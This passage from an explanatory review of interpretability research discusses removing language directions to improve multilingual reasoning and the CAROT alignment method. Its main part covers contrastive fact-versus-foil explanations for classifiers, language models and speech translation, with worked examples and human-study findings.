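The version with the highest accuracy gained 3 points by this measure but lost almost 9 on the combined one, because about a fifth of its answers were in the wrong language. Part of the gain may come from the 512-token limit on answers, which 79% of the unedited model's Telugu answers reached. English answers usually need fewer tokens, so switching to English could let the model finish.

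The 1.6-point gain from removing one direction is more promising but still tentative. Punglia and colleagues used the same problems to choose that version and to measure its performance, and only three of the 37 versions beat the unedited model on the combined measure.

Changing the prompt can produce similar gains in accuracy. When Punglia and colleagues left each problem in its own language but gave Qwen2.5 worked examples in Chinese, accuracy rose by 3.4 points, while the share of answers in the right language fell by 95 points. With English examples, another model, GLM-Z1, gained 6.5 points and also mostly stopped answering in the language of the question. After they added an instruction to answer in that language, 97% of its answers were in the right language, and accuracy was 74.6%, compared with 70.8% for the original prompt. GLM-Z1 could therefore benefit from English while answering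 in another language, without any edit to its representations.

None of this refutes the 2025 results, because the protocols differ. Zhao and colleagues tuned the strength of the edit for each language, while the later test used the same fixed settings for all languages. In the original results for Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers in the right language rose from 80% to 84%, and accuracy rose by 0.9 points. But tuning separately for each language on only 250 problems can pick up chance differences, so such small gains need confirmation on new problems.

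### Keeping the language and replacing the meaning

Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space*, retested the method of Zhao and colleagues on three models and four tasks. The method raised accuracy in eight of the twelve combinations, by at most 2.8 points, and lowered it in the other four. All three models did worse on a test of knowledge and reasoning.

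Their own method, CAROT, uses LEACE to separate the language part and then puts it back. It takes a question and its English translation and works at a single layer:

1. Apply LEACE to every token's representation in both versions. What LEACE removes is the language part, and what remains is the meaning part.
2. Match the tokens of the two versions by their meaning parts, using optimal transport, a technique for pairing two sets of points at the lowest total distance. Tokens without a clear partner can stay unmatched.
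3. Move each matched token's meaning part towards those of its English partners.
4. Add the original language part back, and let the model continue.

Checks on Llama-3.1-8B support the separation. After LEACE, a sentence was closer to its translation than to other sentences in its own language. Some language information remained in languages that LEACE had not been fitted to.

CAROT's largest gain was on a test of factual recall, where Qwen3-4B's score rose from 56.8% to 68.0%. On reading comprehension, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 74.7% to 81.9%, while the share of its answers in the right language fell from 87.7% to 85.3%. In most cases, skipping the LEACE step made the results worse.

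Like the Swahili improvement in the image-search experiment, these gains depend on content from an English translation. They do not come from removing language, since CAROT restores the language part. A fair baseline would therefore be how well the same model answers when simply given the translation.

The method is impractical at scale because it needs a translation, so Yamamoto and colleagues also trained models to produce the adjusted representations on their own. This training beat two other training methods in 11 of 18 comparisons, but it improved the models less than direct editing did. One possible reason is that the language directions moved during training. When the researchers refitted LEACE to the trained Llama model, the new directions were on average 40 degrees from those used in training.

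## Explaining why a classifier chose one label rather than another

Suppose a model reads a short biography and labels its subject a dentist. The subject's job at a medical centre is a good answer to "Why a dentist rather than an accountant?" but a poor answer to "Why a dentist rather than a surgeon?", because surgeons work at medical centres too. In such questions, the outcome to be explained (dentist) is called the fact, and the alternative (accountant or surgeon) is called the foil.

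In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021), Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, including Ravfogel, Elazar and Goldberg, developed a way to explain why a text classifier chose one label (the fact) rather than another (the foil). They argue that people usually have a foil in mind even when they don't name it. Naming it shortens the explanation, which can leave out whatever supports both labels equally.

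### Two different projections

The method removes one feature at a time and measures how much the model's preference for the fact over the foil falls. If the feature is a word, Jacovi and colleagues replace it with the mask token used in the model's training. If it is a more abstract concept, such as gender, they use INLP to remove it from h, the representation that enters the model's final layer. INLP hides information only from linear classifiers, but this limitation matters less here because only a linear layer follows h.

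The second projection is not INLP. The final layer has a weight vector w for each label, and a label's score is wᵀh. The fact's lead over the foil is therefore

w_factᵀh − w_foilᵀh = uᵀh, where u = w_fact − w_foil.

Jacovi and colleagues call u the contrastive direction. The matrix

P_u = uuᵀ/(uᵀu)

keeps the part of h that lies along u and discards everything else. Unlike INLP, it requires no training, because u comes from the model's own weights.

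For example, take a classifier with the weight vectors (2, 0) for dentist, (1, 1) for surgeon and (−1, 0) for accountant, and a biography with h = (1, 0.5). To compare dentist with surgeon, subtract the surgeon vector from the dentist vector, which gives u = (1, −1). Then uᵀh = 0.5 and uᵀu = 2, so projecting h onto u gives 0.25 × (1, −1) = (0.25, −0.25). Suppose that masking one word of the biography changes h to h′ = (0.6, 0.8).

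| Representation | Dentist score | Surgeon score | Accountant score | Dentist's lead over surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = (1, 0.5) | 2 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| P_u h = (0.25, −0.25) | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| h′ = (0.6, 0.8), word masked | 1.2 | 1.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| P_u h′ = (−0.1, 0.1) | −0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

### Measuring the change in preference

To measure a feature's effect, Jacovi and colleagues take the fact's share of the combined probability of fact and foil, and subtract its share after the feature is removed:

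δ = p_fact/(p_fact + p_foil) − q_fact/(q_fact + q_foil).

Here p and q are the probabilities before and after the removal. A positive δ means the word supported the fact over the foil, and a negative δ means it supported the foil. In the example, masking the word lowers dentist's share from 62% to 45%, so δ is about 0.17.

The answer is the same with or without the projection. The model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. The total cancels out of the share, which leaves

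p_fact/(p_fact + p_foil) = 1/(1 + e^(−uᵀh)).

The share thus depends on h only through uᵀh. Projection does not change this number, since

uᵀP_u h = (uᵀu)(uᵀh)/(uᵀu) = uᵀh.

The same holds for h′, so δ cannot change either. Jacovi and colleagues note that the projection "precisely maintains contrastive behavior", and they use another measure when they study the projection by itself. But the argument also applies when they remove a feature first, so every δ they report would be the same without the projection. The measure is contrastive because it ignores all labels except the fact and the foil.

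The projection does change the scores of the other labels. In the example, accountant's probability rises from 3% to 23%, and once the word is masked, accountant has the highest score. The projection preserves the difference between the scores of the fact and the foil, but not the scores themselves, contrary to a footnote in the paper. Dentist's score, for instance, falls from 2 to 0.5.

Jacovi and colleagues measure this wider change with a symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. In the example, it is 0.44 when the foil is surgeon and 0.05 when it is accountant. The projection discards the much that dentist and surgeon have in common, including the information that ruled out accountant. Real biographies show the same pattern. For people the model labelled attorneys, the divergence was 2.195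 with paralegal as the foil and 0.528 with disc jockey.

### What the experiments found

The experiments used RoBERTa-large, a language model similar to BERT, and began with a test in which the right answer was known. The task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Jacovi and colleagues added "Indeed," to the start of every entailment hypothesis and "Though," to all the others, and trained a model on the altered data. The added word should then matter most when entailment is the fact or the foil, and another word should matter most when it is neither. In this test and two like it for the other labels, the method was right in 96 to 98% of cases.

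They then examined three shortcuts that earlier researchers had found in such models. The first is word overlap, where every content word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The second is any clue that lets a model guess the label from the hypothesis alone. The third is negation in the hypothesis, which models tend to treat as a sign of contradiction.

| Shortcut | Fact | Foil | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
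| Word overlap | Entailment | Neutral | 0.433 |
| Word overlap | Entailment | Contradiction | 0.006 |
| Hypothesis-only clues | Entailment | Neutral | −0.031 |
| Hypothesis-only clues | Entailment | Contradiction | −0.005 |
| Negation | Contradiction | Entailment | 0.195 |
| Negation | Contradiction | Neutral | 0.051 |

Overlap thus helps the model choose entailment over neutral but hardly affects its choice between entailment and contradiction. This partly matches the model's behaviour on sentence pairs with full overlap, where it labelled 64% entailment, 29% contradiction and 6% neutral.

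But δ also depends on the size of the fact's initial lead, so the 0.006 does not prove that the model ignores overlap when it rules out contradiction. If the lead falls from 2 to −2, δ is 0.76, but an equal fall from 8 to 4 gives a δ of only 0.02. A small δ can therefore mean that the model had plenty of other evidence.

For negation, INLP gave inconclusive results. Jacovi and colleagues suspect that the last layer no longer represents negation in a detectable form, even if earlier layers use it. So they rewrote 180 hypotheses by hand to add a negation without changing the meaning. "The street is crowded", for example, became "The street is not empty". These edits shifted the model's predictions towards contradiction, mostly away from entailment. Some edits changed the meaning slightly, as when two people "touching each other" became "not far away from each other", so negation may not account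 for the whole effect.

The other task was to identify which of 27 professions a person had from a short biography. Removing gender with INLP had the largest effect on the choice of paralegal over attorney, with a δ of 0.804, so paralegal's average share fell from at least 80% to at most 20%. In the data, 9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys are men. The next largest effects were 0.225 for professor over teacher and 0.108 for accountant over psychologist.

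Masking the names and pronouns in the biographies gave a figure of 0.105 for paralegal over attorney, much lower than the 0.804 from INLP. Other words may also reveal gender, which would explain part of the gap, but INLP may have removed more than gender. Nearly all paralegals in the data are women, so removing gender could also have damaged the model's knowledge of the profession, which is the problem with correlated features that Kumar and colleagues described. Jacovi and colleagues do not report the random-direction control from amnesic probing, so the 0.804 may also include general damage to the model. Even so, under both methods, gender matters most to a paralegal prediction when the foil is attorney.

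### Contrasting next words and spoken words

A language model that predicts the next word chooses among tens of thousands of options, so an explanation without a foil has to cover why the model rejected all the others. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example of GPT-2 continuing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Standard methods usually give the most weight to the word just before the prediction, here "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but little else. A contrastive explanation identifies "dog" as the important word when the foil is "crying", and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

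Yin and Neubig do not use the projection. One of their methods erases each input word in turn and measures how much the target's lead over the foil shrinks. Two others estimate this with far less computation by using gradients, which measure how sensitive the lead is to small changes in each word. When the lead is a difference in raw scores, it again equals uᵀh, with u computed from the output vectors of the two words instead of those of two labels.

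They tested the methods on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where only one sentence is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for instance, "teenagers" is the reason for "themselves" rather than "herself". Contrastive explanations generally ranked the deciding word higher than standard ones did, and the advantage tended to be larger when that word was farther from the predicted word.

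Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, extended the idea to speech translation, where they found a use for δ. When a speaker says "I am curious" in English, an Italian translation must use either *curiosa* (feminine) or *curioso* (masculine). To find out which parts of the recording determine the form used, they masked regions of its spectrogram, a map of the sound's frequencies over time.

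They first scored each region as Yin and Neubig had, by the change in the target's probability minus the change in the foil's. This measure fails when the target is far more likely than the foil. Suppose masking a region halves both probabilities, from 0.9 to 0.45 and from 0.001 to 0.0005. The region scores almost 0.45 even though it has no effect on the choice between the two words. Its δ is zero. A difference in raw scores would also avoid the problem, because it depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. In English-to-French translation, the maps based on differences in probability correlated at 0.93 with ordinary, non-contrastive maps, compared with 0.33 for those based on δ.

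Masking the regions that the δ maps identified also changed the model's choice. When Conti and colleagues masked the top 5% of features, over 70% of the feminine words that the model still translated with either gender form became masculine. The rate of switching for masculine words levelled off at about 30%, perhaps because masculine is the model's default and needs no particular cue.

In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, the same group (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) then used δ to study which features of the audio the model uses to choose a gender. The most important frequencies lay above the pitch range, at the resonances that distinguish vowels and also differ between male and female speakers. Researchers had assumed that the model relies on pitch. Masking up to a fifth of the features changed the gender in 37 to 47% of cases. In 43 to 54% of those, depending on the language, the most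 important word was "I" or another first-person word. For less accurate models the figure was only 15 to 20%. The more accurate model seems to identify who a word refers to and then use the sound of that person's voice.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied the same contrast to the mistakes of modern language models. They took the first wrong token in an answer as the fact and a token that would have led to a correct answer as the foil. Their method traces the wrong token's lead over the foil, again uᵀh, back through the layers to the words of the prompt. In one case, the small model Qwen3-0.6B used a comma although the prompt forbade commas. The trace showed that the word "commas" in the prompt did not reduce the comma's lead, though it did in a larger model.

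The influence of the prompt's words was enough to explain most of the mistakes examined on tests of instruction-following, coding and multi-step tool use. Many mathematical errors remained unexplained, such as a wrong third digit in the value of 1.0175²⁰. The method works only on mistakes that begin at one token and that a single replacement can fix. Depending on the test, only 17 to 41% of failures met the criteria set by the researchers, who also judged which traces counted as explanations.

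### Do people explain this way?

Much of this work appeals to the idea that people naturally explain by contrast. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, tested this idea on 100 biographies of people in five medical professions. Some annotators marked the words that explained why the person was, say, a surgeon, and others marked the words that explained why the person was a surgeon rather than a physician.

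Annotators who had a foil marked about half as many words, 4 on average instead of 8. But they largely chose from the same words, and agreement between the two groups was about as high as agreement within each. Contrastive explanations from models also did not match the human ones any better than standard explanations did. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain by contrast.

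The result is less damaging to the theory than this suggests. The theory predicts that people leave out what fact and foil share, and the annotators did so. In one surgeon's biography, they marked "medical degree", which does not distinguish a surgeon from a physician, only when they had no foil. People asked "Why a surgeon?" may also have supplied their own foil, perhaps someone outside medicine, which would make the two sets of answers similar. The experiment cannot rule this out. The annotators also knew the profession beforehand, so their marks show how people justify a label rather than how they would arrive at one.

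An explanation that resembles a human one is not necessarily useful to people. Eberle and colleagues found that the models relied on gendered words, which no annotator had marked. An explanation that copied the annotators would have hidden this from anyone checking the models for bias.

### Are contrastive explanations useful to people?

One test of an explanation's usefulness is whether it helps people predict what a model will do. Yin and Neubig showed ten graduate students in machine learning the start of a sentence and two possible next words, and asked which one GPT-2 had favoured. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation. Adding a foil raised their accuracy from 64.0% to 65.6% with one type of explanation and from 63.1% to 64.6% with another. Yin and Neubig report these gains as statistically significant, but each is only 12 or 13 answers out of about 800.

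Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested whether contrastive explanations help people learn. They asked 628 people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. Most people got advice from a simulated AI that was right 71% of the time. One group saw why the AI's choice was better than the one an untrained person would probably make, as predicted by a model of earlier participants' answers. When they later worked alone, people in this group chose correctly 47% of the time, compared with 32% for those who had never had AI advice. They also learned significantly more than people whose explanations covered only the AI's choice, and were no less accurate while using the AI. Comparing the AI's choice with a random alternative seemed to help less than comparing it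 with the predicted one, though the difference was only marginally significant. The study measured learning about exercise, not about how the AI worked, and only within a single session.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied programs that choose actions from explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. Winikoff analysed answers from 104 participants, who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone and saw a full explanation of each action, a contrastive one or none. For the robot, median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, it was 3.67 and 3.17. But neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who saw no explanation were more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who saw the full one.

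When asked directly, participants preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. Winikoff suspects that an unsuitable foil led participants to prefer the full explanation in one scenario. The contrastive explanation for flipping a pancake with a spatula compared it with tossing the pancake in the air, so it omitted that the pancake was ready to turn. It would not have helped a participant who was wondering "Why flip it now?" Winikoff therefore advises designers to ensure the foil matches what the user expected, for example by letting the user name it.
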